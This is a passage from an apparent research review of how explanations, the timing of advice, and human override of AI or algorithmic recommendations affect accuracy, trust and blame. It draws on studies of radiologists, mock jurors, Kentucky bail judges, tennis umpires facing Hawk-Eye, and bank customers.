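An explanation is easier to check if the evidence is next to it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. Participants could click to read the two documents behind each verdict before choosing whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

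A third of the participants saw only the verdict and the percentage. Another third saw an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill claim, the explanation was that it misquoted someone who had written that a well-placed turbine could take three years or less to generate as much energy as was used to build it. The rest saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed the passages that had raised or lowered its confidence.

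| | Used the AI's verdict when right | Used the AI's verdict when wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and percentage only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no reliable difference to whether people relied on the AI, but people with an explanation were far less likely to open all the documents. They seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the evidence, as Lane and colleagues describe, though here this did no measurable harm. Most people still opened at least some of the evidence, and one participant commented, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

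Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's verdict 38 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The gap among Spillner and colleagues' participants was 14 points. The comparison is loose because Spillner and colleagues counted only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI, and a test of documents is a different task from guessing a student's future. Warren and colleagues also had no group without access to the documents, so they can't show that the evidence kept people from being misled, though that is still the most likely reason. Their participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions and the explanation as a basis for 52%, and those who trusted the AI less used the evidence more.

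A radiologist's situation is closer to that of Warren's participants than Spillner's, because the radiologist can examine the scan. Someone screening proposals can read the proposal but can't check whether it will succeed.

### Explanations that people avoid

Withholding explanations is harder to justify when the AI might be discriminating. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, even though following it would have made more money. Lenders who saw only the predictions would have had no reason to object. The same kind of explanation increased blame of the developer in Lima's experiments.

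But when participants' bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less often when these were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that they didn't want to learn that their profit came from discrimination. They may also have been protecting themselves from blame, since somebody who follows an AI after reading that it penalises women can't plead ignorance.

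In another experiment, Chan found that participants also neglected explanations because they undervalued them, even when an explanation would have complemented what they already knew and improved their decisions. A hospital that makes explanations optional should probably not expect its staff to open them when they would help.

In a study of military decisions, explanations made people less averse to algorithmic advice and led them to evaluate it more thoughtfully, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). However, Spillner's inexperienced participants also became less averse to bad advice.

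### Overriding an AI that has given its reasons

None of the blame experiments had participants judge an expert who overrides an AI that has explained its recommendation. In Lima's stories the AI decides alone, and Leichtmann's mushroom pickers follow the AI's advice. Some of Lane's evaluators did override recommendations that came with a rationale, but the study measured their decisions and not how other people judged them. The results suggest how observers would judge such an expert, but what follows is inference.

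If the AI in Bernstein's brain bleed story had also circled the bleed, the radiologist would have known exactly where to look, and jurors would have seen the same circle at the trial. If people blame those who could have noticed an error, the circle should make the radiologist look worse than the flag alone did, and 73% of jurors already sided with the patient in that case. If the AI had circled the wrong place, or a piece of bone, dismissing the flag should look much more reasonable, even though the patient did have a bleed.

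The same logic applies to a doctor who wrongly follows the AI. An explanation that made no sense would count against the doctor, because it was a chance to catch the mistake. A fluent, plausible one might count in the doctor's favour, since jurors who find it convincing will understand why the doctor did. This would give doctors a perverse reason to prefer AI systems that produce persuasive text.

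Explanations could therefore make experts less likely to override an AI and more likely to be blamed when they override it wrongly. Experts who anticipate that blame would be even less likely to override the AI. For example, a radiologist who is unsure about a flag would have a written argument for accepting it, and that argument could be used against them in court if they wrongly rejected the flag.

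An expert can also explain why they overrode the AI. A radiologist might write in the report that the bright spot is a calcium deposit, unchanged since an earlier scan. Lima's results suggest that giving a reason may not reduce blame by itself, because the firm got almost the same blame whether its AI gave an ordinary reason or none (3.90 and 3.91). But that reason came from the software, while a doctor's own reason is evidence that the doctor looked, which is most of what a jury wants to know. A written reason would matter for judges too, since Ozer's respondents seemed to want them to use their own judgement, and it is the best proof that they did.

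Recording a reason can also hurt the radiologist. If the radiologist wrote only that the AI usually gets these wrong, jurors would learn that nobody had examined this particular flag, and they could blame the radiologist more, just as the discriminatory explanation increased blame on the developer. The effect of a specific but mistaken reason is harder to predict, because it shows care but also shows exactly what the radiologist saw and misread.

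An experiment could test much of this by adding versions of the brain bleed story in which the AI only flags the scan, also circles the bleed correctly, or also circles the wrong place, each with and without a reason in the radiologist's report. If jurors respond to the content of an explanation, the correct circle should raise the share who side with the patient and the misplaced one should lower it. If they respond mainly to whether reasons are given, as Spillner's inexperienced participants did, both circles should raise it. Detecting a rise from 73% to 83% would take about 270 people per version, roughly twice as many as Bernstein and colleagues used.

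## How the order of judgements and advice changes the result

In the brain bleed story, the radiologist saw the AI's flag before reading the scan. A hospital can also wait to use the AI until the radiologist has reached a verdict. At Virtual Radiologic, a company that reads scans for hospitals, the AI checks a case only after the radiologist has signed the report, according to Carey in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* If the AI and the radiologist disagree, a second radiologist arbitrates and can send the case back, but the first radiologist decides whether to amend the report.

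The timing of the AI's advice could change the radiologist's verdict, because someone who has seen the AI's flag may look at the scan differently. It could also change how observers judge the radiologist, even if the verdict is the same. A routine that impresses jurors may not make doctors more accurate, so the two effects need separate evidence.

### Jurors and the second look

The experiment in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* kept the verdicts the same and varied the radiologist's routine. Some of the 282 mock jurors read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it (a single read). The rest read that the radiologist looked first without the AI and then again with its flag in view (a double read). In both versions, the radiologist wrongly reported no bleed. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce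 Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), jurors first read a definition of the duty of care as the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances.

After the single read, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double read. The gap is 21.8 percentage points, and given the sample sizes, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 points. Penn State's "almost 50% more likely" rounds up the ratio of the two percentages, which is 1.41. The same results also mean that jurors were 86% more likely to side with the radiologist after a double read (47.1% against 25.3%). The gap in points is a good measure to prefer because it is the same whichever side is counted.

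Carey compares the 52.9% with a result from Bernstein's earlier experiment, where 56.3% sided with the patient when the story had no AI. The double read seems to have removed the penalty for overriding a correct AI, but the two figures come from different experiments. Allowing for chance, a penalty of about 8 points could remain.

The second look may have helped the radiologist because jurors gave credit for extra care, or because they reasoned that a bleed missed twice, once with a warning, was hard to see. Carey suggests that a single read may look like passive deference to the machine, but that can't be right, since the radiologist rejected the machine's verdict in both versions. Someone could equally argue that a second chance to catch the bleed makes the radiologist more to blame, but the jurors evidently didn't see it that way.

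The experiment can't show that the order mattered, because the double-read radiologist not only formed an opinion before seeing the flag but also looked twice instead of once. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this when they conclude that reading twice reduces the penalty, "or at least" giving an interpretation before using the AI does. Jurors might have been just as lenient toward a radiologist who looked twice with the flag in view both times. If the story described events in the order they happened, jurors also learned the radiologist's verdict before the AI's in one version and after it in the other.

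AJMC notes that nobody knows whether a double read would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between the extra time a second reading takes and legal risk, and he thinks each practice has to settle it for itself.

### Patients who hear the doctor's opinion first

Patients also seem to prefer a doctor who makes up their own mind before consulting an AI, even when nobody comes to harm. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor, ranging from a routine screening to an emergency involving a detached retina. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in the eye images, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis.

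In the first experiment, with 489 people, the doctor looked at the AI's output and the images together. Participants trusted the doctor's decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis (5.00 out of 7) than when it only highlighted features (5.37). Some wrote, without prompting, that they would rather the doctor reached a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the second experiment, with 570 people, added versions in which the doctor did that.

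| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decisions (1 to 7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlights features, seen from the start | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlights features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, seen from the start | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

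Timing made no difference when the AI only highlighted features. When it suggested a diagnosis, trust was 0.48 points higher if the doctor had judged first, roughly half a standard deviation. Bernstein's result converts to a similar effect size (d of about 0.5). Participants were also less inclined to think a doctor who judged first would overlook their individual circumstances. Many had worried that the AI's suggestion would bias the doctor.

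The effect on willingness to follow the advice was weaker, and the difference between the two AI-diagnosis versions could be due to chance. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every visit ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, so people may have followed the advice to be safe, whatever they thought of the process.

The stories never revealed what the AI had concluded or whether the doctor agreed, so participants didn't know whether the verdicts conflicted. The doctor who judged first also told the patient so, which means the effect of the order can't be separated from the effect of disclosing it. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A doctor who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's output but didn't tell the patient might get no benefit.

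Participants were young (25 on average) and mostly women, and the researchers excluded a third of those who responded. Of the 850, 108 failed a question about whether the doctor had given an assessment before looking at the AI's output. The pattern held when the analysis included those who had misread the story. But about one reader in eight missed the order in a short story written to convey it, so a busy patient may well miss it too.

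### Radiologists who keep their first answer

Evidence on whether judging first improves the doctor's own verdict is much less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start (a one-step workflow). Eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's output and could then revise them (a two-step workflow). Only about half of the AI's flags were right, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but the radiologists' behaviour is still informative.

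When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered before seeing it. The gap could be a sign of anchoring on the AI's flag. Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to the first answer or figure a person encounters.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this by comparing findings just above and just below the 60% confidence score at which the AI flagged a finding. These findings differed little apart from the flag. Radiologists in the one-step workflow reported 20% of findings that scored 55–59% and 48% of those that scored 60–65%, a jump of 28 points. In the two-step workflow, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. Those radiologists had answered before seeing any flag and rarely changed their answers, so most of their jump probably came from real differences between the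 findings. The difference between the two jumps, about 13 points, is therefore an estimate of how much the flag itself swayed radiologists in the one-step workflow.

The flag swayed them whether or not it was right. On findings that radiologists rarely dispute, the one-step group was slightly more accurate than the two-step group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate (91% and 90%), and both did worse than the AI alone (94%). The AI had little extra influence on the one-step group for findings that needed urgent care. When it flagged one of these, the one-step group reported it 67% of the time and the two-step group 65%.

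The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output later changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. They rated the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% among the radiologists who saw its output from the start. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they had reported an urgent finding that it hadn't flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group.

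Jurors were more lenient with a radiologist who looked at the scan again after the flag, but that second look may often be brief. The two-step workflow took no longer than the one-step workflow (a median of 139 seconds per image against 152), partly because many radiologists spent little time on the AI's output. Double reads may therefore be quick because radiologists skip the care that jurors think they are rewarding. The groups had only 8 and 11 people, so all of these comparisons are rough.

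### Harder cases

In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Each doctor sometimes saw the AI's verdict from the start and sometimes only after giving their own. This crossover design compares doctors with themselves, which removes differences in skill between groups. That matters with so few people.

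Judging a case before seeing the AI's verdict helped doctors with cases of medium difficulty, apparently because the verdict then prompted them to reflect. On difficult cases, judging first could make them less accurate. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, since an AI that contradicts a verdict a doctor has just given seems to challenge the doctor's authority, particularly if the doctor is senior. Doctors who saw the AI's verdict from the start resisted it less, but risked accepting it uncritically in simpler cases.

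A simpler explanation could account for part of this. Doctors may be equally reluctant to abandon a first answer in all cases, but first answers are wrong more often in difficult cases, so the same reluctance does more damage there. To show that identity matters, researchers would have to change how threatened the doctors felt while keeping the difficulty the same.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked arousals, which are brief awakenings, in recordings of sleepers' brain activity. They had the AI's help either from the start or as a quality check on their finished work. The quality check improved the accuracy of the total counts that clinicians use more than early help did, but timing by itself made no reliable difference to whether people marked individual events correctly. Many participants still preferred to have the AI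 from the start because they found it more efficient and felt more confident, though one warned that early help might encourage less experienced staff to rely on the AI too much.

### Showing the AI's verdict only when it disagrees

A system can also stay silent unless it disagrees with the person. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people who judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the AI's verdict in view and 40 by answering first and seeing the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. The researchers rotated the order of the conditions and used every pair in every condition, so neither practice nor easy photographs could favour one condition. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

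| Share of all answers | AI's verdict shown from the start | Answer first, AI's verdict shown only if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong in the same way as the AI | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All wrong answers | 7.7% | 6.8% |

People did better with either kind of help than alone, but the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that delaying advice reduces over-reliance on wrong advice but increases under-reliance on right advice. In this experiment, people who answered before seeing the advice made fewer mistakes in their final answers when the AI was right and more when it was wrong, which is the opposite pattern.

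The reason is that people and the AI sometimes make the same mistake. When the AI was wrong, participants had already given the same wrong answer in 26% of cases, so the system had no disagreement to flag. These shared mistakes made up 1.9% of all answers. When the AI's verdict was in view from the start, people gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 2.1% of cases, barely more. Most of those people would probably have made the mistake alone, so counting the full 2.1% as over-reliance would overstate it. Shared mistakes can also go unnoticed when a radiologist and the AI both pass a scan as clear, because nothing prompts a second look.

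When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. This 43-point gap is much wider than the 14-point gap in Spillner and colleagues' study, where people predicted student dropouts, so answering first doesn't stop people from using advice well. Participants were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice, so even people who correctly change their minds may feel unsure.

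In the other two experiments, participants chose whether to ask for help. In one, they could request the AI's verdict. They did so for about a quarter of the pairs, and then followed it more than when it appeared automatically. In the other, they always saw the verdict but could request a score for how similar the faces were. They did this for 13% of the pairs, and then followed the AI less. People probably requested a verdict when they were unsure of themselves and a score when they doubted the AI. These differences may therefore come from who asked for help and when, which is a reason for researchers to control the timing themselves. Neither option improved overall accuracy.

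### What people read first

The order in which observers receive information may also differ from the order in which the expert and the AI worked. A patient's lawyer might open with the AI's flag, while the radiologist's lawyer might open with the radiologist's reading.

None of the juror and patient experiments above varied order separately, but a shopping experiment did. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products found on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI-written summary of customers' opinions or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the summary or the reviews first, and varied whether each source was positive or negative, so the two sometimes contradicted each other.

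On a five-point scale, the AI summary moved people's ratings about 0.9 points in its direction when they read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Negative summaries moved ratings much more than positive ones, especially when people read them first. This may be because people already liked most of the products from the description, so their ratings had more room to fall.

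Wang and colleagues describe the effect of order as anchoring, but if people simply gave more weight to whatever they read first, the reviews should also have lost influence when they came second. A summary may add little for a reader who has already seen four reviews, whereas reviews still add detail after a summary. People who had just read the reviews also had reason to doubt a summary that contradicted them. The order effect may therefore come partly from how much each source adds to the other, rather than from bias.

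Participants didn't always notice what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews for only 16% of products, although it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had for 27–28%. If the same happens in court, asking jurors whether the AI's verdict swayed them wouldn't reliably show whether it had.

The products were easy to judge and the human reviewers were ordinary customers, so the numbers shouldn't carry over to radiologists, but the design could. An experimenter could give jurors the AI's verdict first in half of the stories and the radiologist's first in the other half, without changing anything the radiologist did.

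### Why a change of mind is hard to interpret

In much of the research on advice, including studies using the judge-advisor design, participants give an answer, receive advice and then answer again. Researchers have used this approach with American participants facing hypothetical medical and financial risks. Participants decided whether to act at once or wait for more information, and stated how confident they were. They then learned that either a human expert or an AI had analysed their case and recommended acting or waiting, and they decided again. They changed their decisions more after a human expert's advice than after an AI's, and the size of this gap differed between medicine and finance.

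The comparison between the human and the AI is sound because both groups answered before they got any advice. It doesn't show how much the advice changed people's minds, since some might have changed their answers if they had just been asked again. It also doesn't show what they would have decided if they had seen the advice from the start.

When people give an answer, see advice and then answer again, several things can affect the second answer. The advice is new information, and a sensible person moves towards it if its source is reliable. Thinking again can also turn up something they missed the first time, with or without advice. But people like to be consistent, so they may be reluctant to abandon their first answer. People who see the advice from the start have no earlier answer to reconsider or stick to, but they may anchor on the advice.

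This makes the gap between Fogliato's two workflows ambiguous. The one-step group, which saw the flags from the start, agreed with them more. The flags could have anchored that group, or the two-step group could have been stuck on its own answers. Both probably happened. The one-step group did worse when the AI was wrong, as anchoring predicts. In 95% of disagreements, the two-step group ignored a system that was more accurate than they were, which looks more like attachment to a first answer. The experiment measured only the combined effect, so the size of each is unknown.

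### A design that separates the causes

Separating these processes requires one group that judges the case again without any new input, and another that looks at the case before seeing the AI's verdict but doesn't commit to an answer. Suppose four groups of radiologists each look twice, for the same length of time, at scans showing a subtle bleed that the AI has correctly flagged. The percentages below are invented.

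| Group | First look | Second look | When they answer | Say there is a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Scan only | Scan only | After each look | 40%, then 44% |
| Answer first | Scan only | Scan and flag | After each look | 40%, then 55% |
| Look first | Scan only | Scan and flag | At the end | 60% |
| AI first | Scan and flag | Scan and flag | At the end | 66% |

A simple before-and-after study would contain only the "answer first" group, and its whole 15-point rise (40% to 55%) would appear to come from the flag. The "no AI" group shows that 4 of those points came from looking again, so the flag added 11. The "look first" group had the same information as the "answer first" group at the same moments and differed only in not having stated an answer, so the 5-point gap between them (60% and 55%) measures how much a stated answer holds people back. The "AI first" group differed from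 the "look first" group only in when it saw the flag, so the 6-point gap between them (66% and 60%) is the effect of seeing it early.

In this example, almost half of the 11-point difference between "AI first" and "answer first" comes from people sticking to their initial answers. Comparing only those two orders, as studies of one-step and two-step workflows do, could lead readers to attribute the whole difference to anchoring.

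The experiment would also need scans on which the AI is wrong. If an early flag raises agreement with the AI by 6 points on those scans too, people are following it without judging it, but if it raises agreement only when the AI is right, it is helping them read the scans. Some "look first" participants will settle on an answer in their heads, so the design would understate the effect of committing to an answer. Asking them to describe the image instead of diagnosing it might reduce this problem.

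Researchers can test whether people treat a verdict differently because it comes from an AI by hiding its source. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, along with the marks that a first reader had made. They knew whether the first reader was a radiologist or an AI for only half of the cases. Adding this comparison to the four groups would show whether people resist a late contradiction from a machine more than one from a colleague, as the identity explanation for the physiatrists seems to imply.

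Such an experiment would have to be large, because detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 1,500 independent answers in each. Answers from the same radiologist aren't independent, since a cautious radiologist is cautious on every scan. Nineteen radiologists were therefore too few to settle the question, however many findings each of them judged.

An experiment on jurors would be easier to run. Each juror could judge a radiologist who looked at the image once with the AI's flag in view, one who looked twice with the flag in view both times, or one who looked twice but saw the flag only the second time. If jurors were as lenient with the second radiologist as with the third, they would be rewarding the extra look, and a hospital wouldn't need to hide the AI's output during the first look to get the legal benefit. For each radiologist, half the jurors could hear the AI's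 verdict first and half could hear the radiologist's first. About 1,000 jurors would be enough to detect a drop from 75% to 65% between any two of the routines.

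## Evidence from courts, clinics and other workplaces

Jurors in vignette experiments judge invented doctors, and most people in advice experiments have little to lose if they choose badly. Researchers have also studied bail judges, tennis umpires and bank customers, whose decisions have real consequences. These studies show how people act when an algorithm advises them or can overrule them, but they don't measure how much anybody blames them.

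### How a recommendation changed bail in Kentucky

When the police arrest someone in Kentucky, a court officer interviews the defendant and telephones a judge, who sets bail within a few minutes. The judge can require money for release or grant lenient bail, which requires none. Starting in March 2011, officers used a checklist to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

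In June 2011 a new state law recommended lenient bail for everyone with a low or moderate risk score, without changing how officers calculated the scores. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In about 131,000 cases, it compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, whom the recommendation covered, with high-risk defendants, whom it didn't.

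Lenient decisions rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, even though officers could already tell judges a defendant's risk level before the law. This suggests that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

Part of the rise may have come from another change in the law, which made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call. Albright estimated that judges had used it in about 80% of cases before then. After allowing for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, those close to the high-risk cut-off. In a March 2024 version of the paper, she had put this figure at 50%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new about them from the risk level.

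Judges still overrode the recommendation often. It covered 90% of defendants, but only 32% had received lenient bail before, so even after a 50% rise in lenient bail, judges were demanding money in about half of the cases where the law advised against it. The state recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Many of these overrides therefore probably reflected disagreement with the legislature about how much risk was acceptable, rather than with the algorithm about how risky a defendant was.

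A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people went to jail. This is compatible with Albright's result, because some defendants who have to pay bail can afford it and go home anyway. The brief also reports that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### Do judges expect to share the blame?

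Albright thinks the recommendation worked by making mistakes less costly to judges. Her model assumes that a judge cares only about reputation and that, as in Surden's example, the public notices only the mistakes that come from leniency. The judge is lenient when

chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake < chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose demanding money keeps a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge loses 1 unit of reputation for detaining someone and 5 for a visible mistake. The judge is lenient if the chance of misconduct is below 10% (0.5 ÷ 5). If being able to point to a recommendation cuts the loss from a mistake to 3, the limit rises to about 17%, so more defendants get lenient bail.

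Albright cites some anecdotes that fit the model. New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after setting low bail for someone who went on to commit a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail hadn't matched the risk assessment.

The judges' behaviour fits a fear of blame but doesn't measure blame, and anything else that made leniency more attractive would produce the same pattern. Judges may have followed the recommendation because the legislature had passed it, or treated it as guidance on how much risk the state would tolerate. They are less likely to have followed it to save effort, since a judge could override it by saying a couple of words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Albright has become more cautious about the mechanism. The 2024 abstract mentioned "reputational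 cover", while Albright's current abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

Ozer's respondents didn't blame a judge any less for following an algorithm, so if Kentucky judges were counting on the public to put some of the blame on the algorithm, they may have been wrong. The two results are compatible because judges act on the blame they expect, which can differ from the blame they would get. A direct test would take judges whose lenient decisions ended badly and compare the complaints, hostile news stories and lost votes of those who had a recommendation supporting the decision with those of judges who didn't.

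### Judges who override a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used bail decisions from one American city to study whether judges do better than an algorithm when they override it. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. In the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

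Comparing overridden recommendations with accepted ones would have been misleading, because judges don't choose at random which ones to override. Suppose an algorithm recommends jailing 100 defendants and predicts that 35% of them would be arrested again if released. A judge releases 30, and 5 of those (17%) are arrested. The algorithm may also have predicted a lower rate for those 30, since they may have had the lowest risk scores in the group. When a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, we can't observe whether that person would have been arrested again if released.

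Angelova and colleagues developed a method for estimating how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. It depends on getting judges' aims right. A judge who releases a single mother so that her children can stay at home may accept a higher risk that she misses a hearing. This would count as a mistake if the method included only the aim of preventing misconduct.

If most overrides are no better than chance, a judge who stopped overriding for fear of blame would usually become more accurate. That weakens the accuracy argument for protecting judges' discretion, but it doesn't address Surden's worry that accountability would move from public officials to private companies.

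Elections are a better test of whether judges fear blame, because public scrutiny rises before a known date and falls after it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' rates of misconduct barely changed.

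Together with the Kentucky data, this suggests that judges respond to recommendations in both directions. But a judge who wanted to look tough before an election might jail more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. Albright cites a finding by the same three researchers that judges also become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Bad publicity may therefore affect judges whatever the algorithm recommends.

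### Tennis umpires whom a machine can overrule

In professional tennis, unlike in bail hearings, the algorithm's verdict overrides the human's. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an official's call that a ball landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from camera footage, then shows where the ball landed on a screen in the stadium. If the official was wrong, the call changes in front of the crowd.

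*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) compared 109 men's tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could check every close call in both periods against the same standard, including calls that nobody challenged.

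| Mistakes per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line | Out, but called in | In, but called out | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, officials' first calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Officials made slightly fewer mistakes on their first calls, but after adjustment for shot difficulty and match type, the drop was 1.1 points and could be due to chance. Knowing that a machine would catch their errors didn't seem to make them careless.

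The kind of mistake changed more clearly. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line (less than a third of a ball's width), officials wrongly called it "in" about a quarter of the time without review, and 8.6 percentage points more often with it. When a ball landed up to 20 mm inside, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 points less often with review. On the closest serves, which travel at around 150 km/h, their total error rate rose by 7.3 points.

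Officials who only wanted to avoid being overturned should have shifted toward calling doubtful balls out rather than in, because challenges reversed 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. Almog and colleagues think officials were avoiding the more awkward kind of reversal, in which Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called out was in. The call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. When a ball called in was out, the point is normally over.

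After a reversal, officials also became less likely to make the same kind of mistake on later close calls in the match, and the change was about 9 points larger when the reversed call had been "out". The researchers can't tell whether the cause was embarrassment, a wish to avoid arguments or learning from the correction. A leading tennis official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

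Tournaments didn't adopt the system at random, so other differences between them could explain some of the change. When the researchers included only tournaments they could observe both with and without review, the shift towards "in" was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, a 2024 version of the paper, reported in its abstract that umpires lowered their overall mistake rate and linked this to the psychological burden of being overruled. The 2026 revision supports only a change in the kind of mistakes they made. Almog and colleagues also cite two studies of the challenge system Major League Baseball introduced in 2026, which found that umpires' decisions on close pitches shifted under the pressure of challenges too.

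If officials had kept making their original mistakes, challenges would have left 10.2 errors per 100 close balls. The actual figure was 9.0, so challenges helped more than a forecast based on the old mistakes would have predicted, provided wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls matter equally. If a wrong "in" call did more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, the forecast would have overstated the benefit. A forecast could overstate the benefit in the same way at a company like Virtual Radiologic, where an AI checks each report after the radiologist has signed it. If radiologists found it more embarrassing for the AI to catch a missed bleed than a false alarm, they would probably start reporting more doubtful bleeds, and hospitals would have to decide whether the extra scans were worth it.

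Concern for their reputation can also lead people to reject an AI's advice. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which people ignored an AI's recommendations because of how following them would look, even though other people's opinions didn't affect their pay. An expert may therefore fear looking reckless for overriding an AI and dependent for following it, and it isn't obvious which fear is stronger in a given workplace.

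### Bank customers and the banker's final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks to study how customers react when a human has the final say over an AI's advice. They built a model that advised customers on investing in personal loans and let bankers change its output. The bankers significantly changed the type of advice but not its average quality.

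The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision, received advice and made a final decision. About a third, chosen at random, got advice from the AI alone. The rest got the bankers' version, with a label that either said truthfully that a banker had worked with an AI or mentioned only a human.

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. This made them better off, because the advice was good. For advice involving a banker, mentioning the AI in the label made no significant difference, so customers don't seem to have thought that the AI made a banker's advice better or worse.

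The two labels can be compared directly because the advice was the same under both. The comparison with the AI alone is less direct, because the bankers had altered the advice and customers may have liked the new version better. In an online experiment, Yang and colleagues found no evidence that people followed the bankers' advice because they thought it was better. They concluded that a human's involvement mainly increased emotional trust, which matters more when people feel uncertain.

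A banker's approval can therefore make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is "for better or worse", because customers might also follow bad advice more closely. The customers never learned whether the banker had overridden the AI, so the experiment shows how they reacted to human oversight, not to a disagreement between the banker and the AI. In Choi's hospital experiments, people who already knew that a patient had come to harm gave the hospital little credit for having a doctor who only oversaw the AI. Oversight may reassure people before a decision but matter much less to them after a bad result.

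### What doctors and patients say

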